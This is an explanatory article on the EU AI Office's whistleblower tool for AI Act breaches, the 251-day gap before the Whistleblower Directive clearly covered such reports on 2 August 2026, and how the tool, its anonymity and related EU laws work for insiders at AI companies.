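# The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool and the gap in legal protection before August 2026

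## The two laws and why their dates did not match

On 24 November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online channel through which people who work with AI companies can report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and some AI systems. The EU law against retaliation, meaning harm at work for reporting, did not expressly cover reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026, which left a protection gap of 251 days.

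The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and it applies in stages. The law against retaliation is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A regulation binds companies and people directly. activeMind.legal's *Article 113* page reproduces the AI Act's closing words, which say that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A directive instead requires governments to pass national law, a step that lawyers call transposition, and member states had until 17 December 2021 to do this for the Whistleblower Directive. So an engineer in Dublin who loses her job over a report sues under Irish law, which must give her at least the protection the Directive requires.

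Anonymity, confidentiality and legal protection each protect an insider in a different way. Anonymity means the authority that receives the report does not know who sent it. Confidentiality means the authority may know the name but must not reveal it. Legal protection gives the insider grounds to go to court if the employer finds out or guesses who sent the report and retaliates. The AI Office's whistleblower tool offers anonymity and a commitment to confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, but legal protection has to come from legislation.

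### What the AI Act asks of model providers

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind the well-known chatbots, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. Under Article 2 of the *EU AI Act*, as hosted by AGORA, the law applies to providers whether or not they are based in the EU.

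The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the duties of model providers. A provider must keep technical documentation of its model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Systemic risk roughly means a risk that comes with the most powerful models and could do serious damage across the EU to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

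Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate the systemic risks they find, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* page shows. They must also secure the model against attackers.

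Of these duties, only the training summary requires a public document. If a company left a bad test result out of its technical file, the people who ran the test would be best placed to notice, which is why a reporting channel is useful in practice.

The AI Office receives the reports because it supervises these providers. The Act treats every reference to the Office, which is not a separate agency, as a reference to the Commission. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the Office may evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions. Fines for breaking the model rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*.

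The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before then. An insider worried about a system that a laboratory runs only in-house may therefore have no breach to report. Koivula and Koch wrote a guide to the two laws for a website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. They consider it unclear whether people who report risks from purely internal use would be protected even after August 2026.

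### How the Directive protects a person who reports

The Directive protects a wide range of people but covers a narrow range of subjects. Article 4 covers anyone who learned of a breach through work: employees, civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, paid and unpaid trainees, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers people who have since left and job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. Protection extends to people who helped make the report and to colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation over it.

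Koivula and Koch read the Directive as covering only people whose working relationship falls under EU law. That includes a person abroad on an EU employment contract, regardless of citizenship. It seems to exclude an engineer in California on a Californian contract, even though the AI Act binds her employer.

To qualify for protection under Article 6, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe, when she reports, that her information is true and falls within the scope of the Directive. A reasonable suspicion is enough, even if it proves wrong, and so is evidence of a breach that is very likely to happen or of an attempt to hide one. Someone who knowingly reports false information faces penalties instead of protection.

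Once she qualifies, retaliation against her is unlawful, and so are threats and failed attempts to retaliate. Besides dismissal, Article 19 covers withholding promotions or training, giving bad references, letting a temporary contract lapse, damaging someone's reputation on social media, and referring them to a psychiatrist. It also covers blacklisting across an industry, which is probably a serious risk in a field with few large employers.

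The rule on proof may help a whistleblower more than the list does. Suppose a safety tester reports in March and her employer dismisses her in June, citing poor performance. Ordinarily she might have to prove her manager's motive. Under Article 21(5), she only has to establish that she reported and that she suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the dismissal was retaliation for the report, and the employer must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds.

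If the employer fails, she can claim full compensation. She can also ask for interim relief, a court order that preserves the status quo during the case, in the form national law provides. Koivula and Koch mention reinstatement and back pay among the remedies. Member states must also penalise those who retaliate.

The Directive also limits whistleblowers' liability, which matters to people in AI companies because so much of what they handle is secret. A person who reports under the Directive does not violate a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She has a defence if her employer sues over trade secrets, copyright or defamation. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. An employment contract cannot waive these rights, and Article 24 expressly rules out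 arbitration clauses that would do so.

A whistleblower can report by three routes. The first is the employer's internal channel, which every company with 50 or more workers must have. The second is an external report to a national authority, which the whistleblower can make without trying the internal channel first. The employer and the authority must each acknowledge a report within seven days, with narrow exceptions for the authority, and give feedback within three months, which the authority can extend to six in justified cases.

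The third route, going public, has stricter conditions. The Directive protects people who go public after reporting externally, whether or not they reported internally first, if no appropriate action followed in time. It also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an external report would lead to retaliation or be unlikely to succeed.

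The AI Office is an EU body, not one of the national authorities that receive external reports. Article 6(4) protects people who report to EU institutions, bodies, offices or agencies under the same conditions as people who report externally. However, the fixed deadlines for acknowledgement and feedback bind only the national authorities. Before the tool existed, Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could then pass the case to the EU level.

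Article 6(4) also requires the breach to fall "within the scope of this Directive". The Directive covers only breaches that harm the EU's financial interests, breaches of internal market rules such as competition law, and breaches of the acts listed in its Annex. Those acts fall into ten areas, which include product safety, consumer protection and data protection but not artificial intelligence. A report about an AI product could already qualify if it also revealed, say, a misuse of personal data. It did not clearly qualify if it revealed only that a provider had skipped the adversarial testing in Article 55 of the AI Act.

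### Where the dates come from

Lawmakers can bring a new law under the Directive by adding it to the Annex. By the end of 2024 six later acts had amended the Directive, including the Digital Markets Act, but the AI Act was not one of them. Its drafters instead made the link in Article 87 of the AI Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* page reproduces the article's single sentence, which provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. The reason, according to Recital 172 in the Act's explanatory preamble, is that people who blow the whistle on infringements of the Act should have the protection of EU law.

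An article of the AI Act has no effect before its date of application, which Article 113 sets. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* gives the version in force when the tool opened, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions. Chapters I and II, which contain the definitions and prohibit practices such as social scoring, applied from 2 February 2025. Chapter V, which sets out the duties of model providers, applied from 2 August 2025. One section of Chapter III, the chapter on governance, the chapter on penalties (except the article on fines for model providers) and Article 78, on how authorities must treat confidential information, applied from the same date.

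Article 87, which protects whistleblowers, is not among the exceptions, so it applies from the general date. Article 78, which protects confidential information, much of it the companies' own, is also in Chapter IX, on monitoring and enforcement, but the legislators made it apply a year earlier.

The intervals follow by subtraction.

| What began | Date | Time until Article 87 applied |
|---|---|---|
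| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | 18 months |
| Duties of general-purpose AI model providers | 2 August 2025 | 12 months |
| The AI Office's whistleblower tool | 24 November 2025 | 251 days |

The 12-month gap mattered mainly for people working on newer models. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under Article 111(3) in the consolidated text that EdLaw reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so they could have breached little in Articles 53 and 55 during that gap. The 18-month gap mattered for anyone who saw a prohibited practice.

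It is unclear whether the delay was deliberate. Recital 179, attached to Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* page, justifies the early start of the prohibitions by the unacceptable risk of certain uses, and the early start of the model duties by the pace of the technology. It does not mention whistleblowers. A charitable reading is that Article 87 was timed to start with enforcement. The AI Office's investigative powers over model providers are in the same chapter, in Articles 88 to 93, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has enforcement against those providers starting on 2 August 2026 too. Protecting people who reported a breach may have looked less urgent if nobody could yet fine a company for it.

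That reasoning is weak from the employee's point of view, because her employer can dismiss her on the day it learns of the report, whether or not the AI Office can open a case. The duties also applied before the fines did, so there were breaches to report. Adding Article 87 to the list of provisions that applied from August 2025, which included Article 78, would have removed the 12-month interval and cut the 18-month one to six months. The AI Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, changed other dates in Article 113 but not the date for Article 87.

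The gap existed from the Act's adoption in June 2024, before the Commission launched the tool in November 2025. The Directive did not expressly cover an employee who wrote to a national authority about a prohibited practice in March 2025, or one who used the tool a year later. Before the launch, few people outside the field had reason to work out the mismatch, which lay in cross-references between the two laws. Once the Commission was asking insiders to come forward, it had to tell them where they stood. *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (Law Society of Ireland, 2025) quotes the Commission's statement at the launch that the Directive's protection would extend to reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026.

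The Commission's statement may itself have weakened legal protection for some insiders. Article 6 of the Directive protects a person who reasonably believes that her information is within the Directive's scope, even if she is mistaken. An insider who had read the statement would have found that belief harder to defend, at least if her report concerned only the AI Act.

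## How the reporting tool works

The tool opened on 24 November 2025, after several groups had asked for one like it. The most detailed request came from the experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that model providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the statement that Zacherl and the other chairs and vice-chairs published with the final text in July 2025. They considered the existing legal protection limited and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel with anonymous communication. They also recommended giving its users the same rights as people who report to a national authority, including response deadlines, the option of going public and clarity about disclosing trade secrets.

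The AI Office could build an anonymous channel and promise deadlines by itself, and it did both. Rights to go public or to disclose trade secrets have to come from legislation. At the launch, the Commission told insiders that they had no legal protection against retaliation if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

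Campaigners had wanted a channel too, including Blueprint for Free Speech, which published *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which puts insiders in touch with lawyers, surveyed people at leading AI companies. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes one respondent as saying a dedicated channel "would be extremely valuable" if people could be certain they were authorised to use it. Another thought it would help "normalize and institutionalize whistleblowing". AIWI quotes only these two and gives no totals, so the survey is evidence of some demand inside the companies but doesn't show how much.

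### Who may report, and about what

To use the tool, a person needs a professional connection to a company it covers, which at launch meant a model provider. The Commission's list, as quoted by Creatives Unite, included current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders, and members of the company's administrative, management and supervisory bodies. AIWI read the group more broadly, as anyone who learned of the problem through work, including contractors and suppliers. Exactly who is on the list probably matters little for anonymous reports, because the Office cannot check the job title of someone who gives no name, so the detail in the report has to show that the person was in a position to know.

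The Commission invited reports on any internal practices of model providers that might break the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute guide gives the example of a provider that has not properly secured a model with systemic risk. The Commission also welcomed information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", which is much broader than the Act. An insider could report a worrying practice without first working out which article it broke.

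The Commission later widened the tool from models to some AI systems. A system is a product that runs on a model, such as a chatbot app. By January 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) described the tool as open to people connected to providers of "certain AI systems". By August 2026, the European Commission's page on the tool specified AI systems "falling within the AI Office's enforcement remit".

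Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains which AI systems the Office supervises. They are mainly systems built by the developer of the underlying model or by a company in the same corporate group. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. So an engineer who works on a model developer's own chatbot can now report a problem with the chatbot as well as with the model. Someone at a start-up that sells recruitment software built on another company's model would normally have to go to a national authority.

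For the systems it does cover, the tool takes reports about prohibited practices, transparency duties and the rules for high-risk systems.

The Commission has been inconsistent about whether the tool covers deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work without having developed it. The tool's page mentions only providers, but the Commission's page about complaints describes the tool as open to people connected to "AI providers or deployers". Latvijas Banka also includes deployers. An employee of a deployer would have to ask, or submit a report and see whether the Office accepts it.

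### From the form to the feedback

A report starts with a web form. Latvijas Banka's link to the form leads to Integrity Line, a commercial whistleblowing platform. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language and send information in any relevant format, according to the Law Society of Ireland. They can also attach documents. Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025) mentions that the tool has a translation function.

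The tool also gives whistleblowers a secure inbox, so the Office can reply to them even if they report anonymously. Suppose a safety tester reports that her company left a failed test out of its technical file, and the Office needs to know which version of the model she means. It can ask her through the inbox, and she can answer without giving her name. She can also follow the progress of her report there.

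Pingen gives the fullest timetable. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days. Within fourteen working days, it tells the reporter whether it has the legal authority to handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, it tells the reporter what it has done about the report. Someone who reported on the opening day could expect confirmation by 3 December 2025, a decision on the Office's authority by 12 December, and feedback around the end of February 2026, or the end of May in an exceptional case.

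AIWI gives the first deadline as seven days, while Pingen gives it as seven working days. The Directive also requires seven days of national authorities, but Pingen's version is probably exact, since she counts the next deadline in working days too. Her deadline is two to four days later than AIWI's, or more if there is a public holiday.

If the Office lacks authority over a case, it refers the case to the appropriate national channel. Blueprint for Free Speech expected this for reports about less powerful systems. The Office also advises on the process and on whether the tool is the right place for a concern, so insiders can ask before handing over any documents.

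The AI Office took on these deadlines voluntarily, because the Directive's do not bind EU bodies. The Office could not enforce the rules for model providers until 2 August 2026, so anyone who reported a provider before February 2026 was due feedback, even on the six-month timetable, before the Office could compel the provider to answer questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, exactly nine months after the tool opened.

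It is hard to tell how well the procedure has worked because, as of early December 2026, there appear to be no public figures on how many reports the Office has received, how many it found to be outside its competence, or how often it met its deadlines.

### Anonymity and confidentiality in a hard case

Insiders can use the tool without giving their names, but they stay anonymous only as long as nothing else in the report identifies them. Those who do give their names rely on the Office's promise of confidentiality. Pingen notes that, before August 2026, the Commission regarded this promise as the primary safeguard for people reporting breaches of the AI Act.

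According to AIWI, three dedicated members of staff receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. The Office has also voluntarily committed to the confidentiality standard that the Directive sets for national authorities. AIWI called this commitment unprecedented for an EU-level body and thought the tool better in this respect than the Commission's channel for reports about large digital platforms.

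AIWI disclosed that it had advised the Office during the drafting of the tool's policies and public communication, so its praise is partly for a project it had worked on. It based its comments on what the Commission published on launch day, and wrote that it could not verify the safeguards in practice. Nobody seems to have published an independent check since.

Some reports can reveal who sent them even if the Office keeps every promise. Suppose that only five employees have seen a memo in which a manager decides to leave a failed test out of the technical file, and one of them uploads it anonymously. Encryption keeps the memo unreadable to anyone who intercepts it or steals a copy from the server. But the Office has to read the memo to use it, and sooner or later it has to ask the company about the missing test. The company then looks up who opened the memo and finds five names. The manager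 may well remember that one of the five had argued against the decision.

In this case the Office has revealed nothing about her, because it never knew who she was. Even if she had signed the report and the three members of staff had kept her name secret, the company would still have had its list of five. Encryption does not help because the employer already has the memo and the access log, and needs only a question from the Office that points to them.

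The Directive's confidentiality rule can help a little. Article 16 protects the reporter's name and any information from which someone could deduce her identity, directly or indirectly. If the Office applies that standard strictly, it should not show the company the memo without her consent, and it should avoid questions that only a reader of the memo could ask. For example, it could request all the test results for the model instead of only the missing one. It could also use the inbox to ask her who else has seen the memo before it contacts the company. These precautions take time, and they may not be enough if the memo is the only evidence. Article 16 also permits disclosure of the reporter's identity when the law requires it for an investigation or a court case.

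The industry's small size makes such cases more likely. The chairs of the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties for models with systemic risk, and the team that runs any one safety test may be small. A submitted file may also contain its author's name or a hidden mark unique to one person's copy. The choice of language can narrow down who wrote a report, as with one in Estonian about a large American company, so English would usually be safer.

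An insider in this position can leave the memo out and describe where the Office should look. That protects her better than any setting in the tool, but it gives the Office less evidence. She also has a reason to keep her access to the inbox, because to rely on the Directive's rule on proof if her employer retaliates, she will have to show that she made the report.

### The two channels that require a name

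The AI Office runs two other channels for alleged breaches of the AI Act, and neither accepts anonymous submissions. The complaint tool, based on Article 85 of the Act, is open to any person or organisation, including consumers and campaign groups with no professional connection to the company. Complainants have to give their identity and contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description. The European Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially and asks for consent before it refers one to a national authority.

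Downstream providers, companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model, have a separate channel under Article 89(2). According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), such a company has to explain why it qualifies, give reasons for its complaint and email a signed form. A company might use the channel if a model provider refused to give it technical information that the Act requires.

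| Channel | Who may use it | Subject | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | General-purpose AI models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream providers' channel | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |

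The complaint tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. The Office has one channel for insiders to report these breaches and another for business customers, but none for the general public. An academic who found that a provider's public summary of its training data was false could not report it through any of the three unless she had a professional connection to the provider or built products on its model.

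## The dispute over reporting without full protection

The groups that commented on the launch mostly welcomed the tool while pointing out the gap in legal protection. Blueprint for Free Speech urged other countries to follow the EU's example, but noted that whistleblowers would have to rely on the AI Office's promise of confidentiality until August 2026. AIWI called the launch "excellent news" and listed the missing protection first among the tool's limitations. Digital Watch's news summary, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, was the bluntest, describing early whistleblowers as "exposed to employer retaliation". The dispute was fairly mild, since none of them seems to have asked the Commission to delay the launch.

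Their worry amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Commission invited insiders to report breaches of the AI Act.
2. A report can reveal who wrote it, even if the channel is secure.
3. Until 2 August 2026 the Whistleblower Directive did not expressly cover breaches of the AI Act.
4. So people who reported before that date took a risk that later users would not.

The conclusion is slightly too broad, because AIWI and Blueprint both expected that people working in the United States would get no EU protection before or after August 2026.

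The Commission invited insiders to report, telling them in its FAQ, as quoted by Creatives Unite, that they "may be among the first to notice potential breaches of the law". On the day the tool opened, it also disclosed that full legal protection would not begin until August 2026. Digital Watch reported that experts welcomed this openness. The disclosure let insiders decide whether to wait, but it didn't lower the risk for anyone who reported before then.

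The Commission responded to the worry that a report can expose the person who made it by pointing to confidentiality, the main safeguard until August 2026. Confidentiality does not help a whistleblower whose employer has already identified her. Article 6(3) of the Directive covers that case by letting anonymous whistleblowers keep their legal protection if they are later identified.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that between 57% and 67% of a random sample of notable whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and that whistleblowing harmed the career prospects of 43% to 57%. The ranges allow for missing information. The sample was drawn from public lists and covered cases from 1978 to 2020, 73% of them American. Only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously, so the figures mostly describe people whose names were known. The rate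 of retaliation among all whistleblowers may well be lower, because a dismissal probably helps to make a case famous.

They also found that half of the whistleblowers first raised the problem inside their organisation. An engineer who complains to her manager in November and reports to the AI Office in January has already given her employer reason to suspect her, and no feature of the tool can change that.

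Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, defended the early launch by comparing it with American practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, accepts tips from abroad even though it can do little to protect the people who send them. According to AIWI, people outside the United States received 20% of the SEC's whistleblower rewards in 2021, so some people do report without protection. But the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting sanction, as Beri and Baker note. That is some compensation for a lost career, and the AI Office offers no such payment.

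A better defence of the launch is that the legal gap existed with or without the tool. Insiders could already write to the Office, with fewer safeguards and no more legal protection, and the tool made those reports safer. But it probably also attracted some people who would otherwise have waited until August 2026, and so increased their risk.

Waiting until August might have done little harm in some cases. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office spent the year before August 2026 supporting implementation, receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. A report in January could inform one of those dialogues, but the Office could not yet order the provider to fix anything. An insider whose evidence wasn't urgent could reasonably have seen a lawyer first and reported in August.

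### Did the Directive already cover the AI Act as a product safety law?

Koch's organisation, AIWI, also disputed the premise that the Directive did not cover the AI Act. It argued that the Act is a product safety law and that the Directive already covered such laws.

The argument has some merit, because the AI Act borrows much of its design from EU product law. For example, the provider of a high-risk AI system must put it through a conformity assessment and give it a CE mark, as a manufacturer must with a lift. Product safety and compliance is also one of the ten areas in Article 2 of the Directive.

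But within each area, the Directive covers only the acts listed in its Annex. In the EU's consolidated text, the product safety part of the Annex lists the general product safety directive, the framework directive on motor vehicles, and laws on defence products, weapons and explosives precursors, but not the AI Act.

One entry in the Whistleblower Directive's Annex could still cover the AI Act indirectly. It applies to laws on manufactured products that appear in two lists at the end of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which governs how authorities check products on the market. If legislators add a law to those lists, the Directive arguably covers it from then on. In July 2026, however, the current version of the regulation still dated from 23 May 2024, three weeks before the EU adopted the AI Act. The AI Act's full title names nine laws that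 it amends, and the regulation is not one of them. The Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products that followed four months later, did amend the regulation to add itself to the list.

The best text Koch's side could cite is probably Article 74 of the AI Act, which applies the regulation on product checks to AI systems and treats them as products for that purpose. But Article 74 is in the same chapter as Article 87, which extends the Directive to the AI Act, and both started to apply on the same day, so Article 74 could not have helped anyone in January 2026.

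Article 74 is also about AI systems, and under Recital 97 of the Act, a general-purpose model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. A chatbot app that consumers download looks much like a product. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, look less like one when they sit on the developer's server and other companies only send requests to them. EU law increasingly treats software as a product, and the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, does so expressly. But that directive covers liability for damage and adds nothing to the Whistleblower Directive's list. Koch's argument is therefore weakest for the duties of model providers, which are the duties the tool covered when it opened.

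If Koch were right that the Directive already covered the whole Act, Article 87 would have little effect, and courts are reluctant to read a provision as having no effect. Koch could reply that only part of the Act is about product safety and that Article 87 extends protection to the rest, such as the ban on social scoring and the requirement that some organisations assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. This is a fair reply, but it would mean giving up the claim that the Directive already covered the whole Act. A court would also still have to decide whether Article 55, on models with systemic risk, is a product safety rule.

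Another argument does not depend on the Annex. The Directive also covers breaches "relating to the internal market", and it gives competition and state aid rules only as examples. Because the EU adopted the AI Act largely under its power to regulate the internal market, breaches of the Act could arguably qualify. But a court might well reject this reading, because most of the laws in the Annex would then qualify anyway and there would be little point in listing them.

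Despite its own argument, AIWI told insiders on the same page that they would have no legal protection from retaliation in the EU until August 2026, and advised them to see a lawyer before reporting. Koch and Koivula likewise accepted in their guide that the Directive did not yet cover violations specific to the AI Act.

If a whistleblower had been dismissed from her job, the argument might still have helped her lawyer. Because it came from a specialist organisation, it would lend some support to her claim that she reasonably believed the Directive covered her report, whatever the Commission had said at the launch.

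### When another EU law applied

AIWI also made a narrower claim, that many breaches of the AI Act may also break existing product safety laws. This is much easier to defend. The Commission similarly told insiders, according to the Law Society of Ireland, that some reports about AI might already qualify for protection, particularly those about product safety, consumer protection, personal data or information security. A fault in the AI that controls an industrial robot could break the EU's machinery rules, which the Directive covers. Falsely advertising a chatbot's abilities could break consumer law.

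The same conduct can breach both the AI Act and a law listed in the Directive's Annex, in which case the Directive may protect the person who reports it. The Commission's FAQ therefore slightly overstated the gap when it said there was "no legal protection" for people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. Pingen is more exact in saying that the Directive would not "automatically" apply to such reports.

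Suppose that in January 2026 an engineer in the EU office of a model provider finds that dozens of contractors can copy the weights of the company's newest model using one shared password. The model carries systemic risk, so Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity. The company released the model in October 2025, after the duties began to apply, so it does not get the extra time allowed for older models. The engineer reports the problem through the tool. Three weeks later her employer dismisses her and cites a reorganisation.

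She meets most of the Directive's conditions. She learned of the problem at work, had good reason to think it was true, and reported it to an EU office. But the Directive may not cover her report, because the only law it concerns is the AI Act. If the Directive does not apply, she loses the presumption that her dismissal was retaliation, as well as the Directive's defence if the company sues her for breaking her non-disclosure agreement.

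She could still bring an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal under national law. She could also invoke freedom of expression, as a German nurse did after her employer dismissed her for filing a criminal complaint about conditions in a care home. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in the nurse's favour in *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011). But in such cases judges weigh the employee's interests against the employer's, so the outcome is hard to predict.

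The result would also depend on the country. Article 2(2) of the Directive allows member states to protect reports on more subjects than the Directive requires. Irish law, for example, protects workers who report a failure to comply with almost any legal obligation. An engineer in Dublin may therefore already have been protected, although she would have needed to check that the law covered a report sent to Brussels. She would have had much less protection in a country that had adopted only the Directive's list.

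If the same server also holds users' chat logs, the shared password is probably also a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because Article 32 requires appropriate security for personal data. The GDPR is listed in the Directive's Annex, so if the engineer reports the risk to the chat logs and her employer dismisses her, the Directive protects her in January 2026 and she benefits from the presumption of retaliation.

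She would do better to send this version to her national data protection authority. Article 6(4) protects reports to "relevant" EU bodies, and the AI Office does not enforce the GDPR. She would also have to be careful to attach only what is necessary to reveal the breach. A record of who can open the chat logs would qualify, but a confidential test of the model's hacking abilities probably would not.

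The engineer can choose this version only if the facts support it. If the server holds only the weights, she might argue that the weights themselves contain personal data, though that would be harder to argue than a case about chat logs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

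The EU's main network security law, the NIS2 Directive, applies to listed kinds of organisation, such as cloud services and data centres. Developing an AI model does not by itself put a company on the list, so the directive may not cover a complaint about a shared password, even though its subject seems a closer fit. A provider that also runs a cloud service might come under it.

Her protection would therefore depend on what else was on the server, which has little to do with how dangerous a theft of the weights would be. A careful insider also had a reason to take her evidence to a data protection authority, even though the AI Office could better understand the risk from the model.

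### What the Code of Practice promises

A company can promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers even where the law doesn't require it. The March 2025 draft of the EU's Code of Practice for model providers included a separate commitment by signatories not to retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. The final text of July 2025 has no separate commitment and instead covers retaliation under Measure 8.3, on risk culture.

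That measure requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture", as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. They must also take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for managing systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. The Code's examples of signs of a healthy culture include that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true, and that it tells staff about its whistleblower protection policy every year.

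This is weaker than the draft. The examples illustrate the measure, so a signatory could argue that it satisfies the measure in other ways. Still, a company that dismissed an engineer for contacting the AI Office would find it hard to claim a healthy risk culture. Not every provider signed the code, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

An employee cannot enforce the Code herself. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act gives EU citizens no private right of action, so they cannot sue a company for breaking it. The AI Office can consider a signatory's conduct when it supervises the company, but even a fine would not reinstate an employee who had lost her job.

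The promise could help her indirectly. If her employer had signed the Code, she could cite it in an unfair dismissal case as evidence of how the company had said it would behave. If the company had also put the promise into a written staff policy, some national courts might treat the policy as part of her employment contract, and she could then sue for breach of it. Her report about the shared password concerned a systemic risk, so the Code's wording fitted it better than the Directive's Annex did, but she would have to persuade a court to give that wording legal force.

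## What changed on 2 August 2026 and what did not

Article 87 of the AI Act, which extends the Whistleblower Directive to reports about the Act, began to apply on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, which the EU published nine days earlier, did not delay it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changes no article of the Act between Articles 77 and 95. It does amend Article 113, which sets the dates, by rewriting two exceptions and adding a third, but none of them concerns Article 87, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies.

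The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The transparency rules in Article 50, on chatbots, AI-generated content and deepfakes, still took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

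### Reporting a breach of a rule that does not apply yet

Suppose that in October 2026 an employee of a recruitment software company discovers that nobody has checked the product for bias, a check that the high-risk rules will later require. Article 87 would not cover a report about this, because it covers "infringements" of the Act, and a company cannot infringe a rule that does not yet apply to it.

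The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so she could argue that her employer is very likely to commit one. This argument is hard to win because the company has until December 2027 to comply. Under the amended Article 111, most high-risk systems on the market before the rules start will have to follow them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so her employer's current product may never have to comply.

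The argument is stronger when the rule is about to apply. The Omnibus banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Someone who reported in November that her company had no plans to fix such a system could reasonably say that a breach was very likely.

The recruitment employee might also be protected if she honestly but mistakenly believed that the rules already applied. The Directive protects people who reasonably believe that their report falls within its scope, and for two years the published date for these rules was 2 August 2026. A software tester could easily have missed the postponement, but a compliance officer could hardly claim to have missed it. The recruitment employee may not need the AI Act, since recruitment software processes personal data and the Directive already covers breaches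 of data protection law.

### Why the date alone may not protect an employee

The Directive takes effect through national law. Since 1986 the EU's Court of Justice has held that a person cannot enforce a directive directly against a private employer, and most AI developers are private companies.

A court would probably reject an employee's argument that Article 87, as part of a regulation that binds companies directly, makes the Directive's rules bind them too. Article 87 applies the Directive as it stands, and the Directive only requires member states to prohibit retaliation. National judges must interpret their own law in line with EU law as far as its wording allows, which helps the employee if the wording is loose. If the national law has a closed list of subjects that omits the AI Act, judges may be unable to help her. She could then try to sue the state for failing to implement EU law,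 but that would be slow and would not get her job back.

In their guide for the Future of Life Institute, written before 2 August 2026, Koivula and Koch warned that some member states might lag behind. They also noted that a 2024 Commission report had found problems in several national laws, including the subjects the laws covered and their protection against retaliation.

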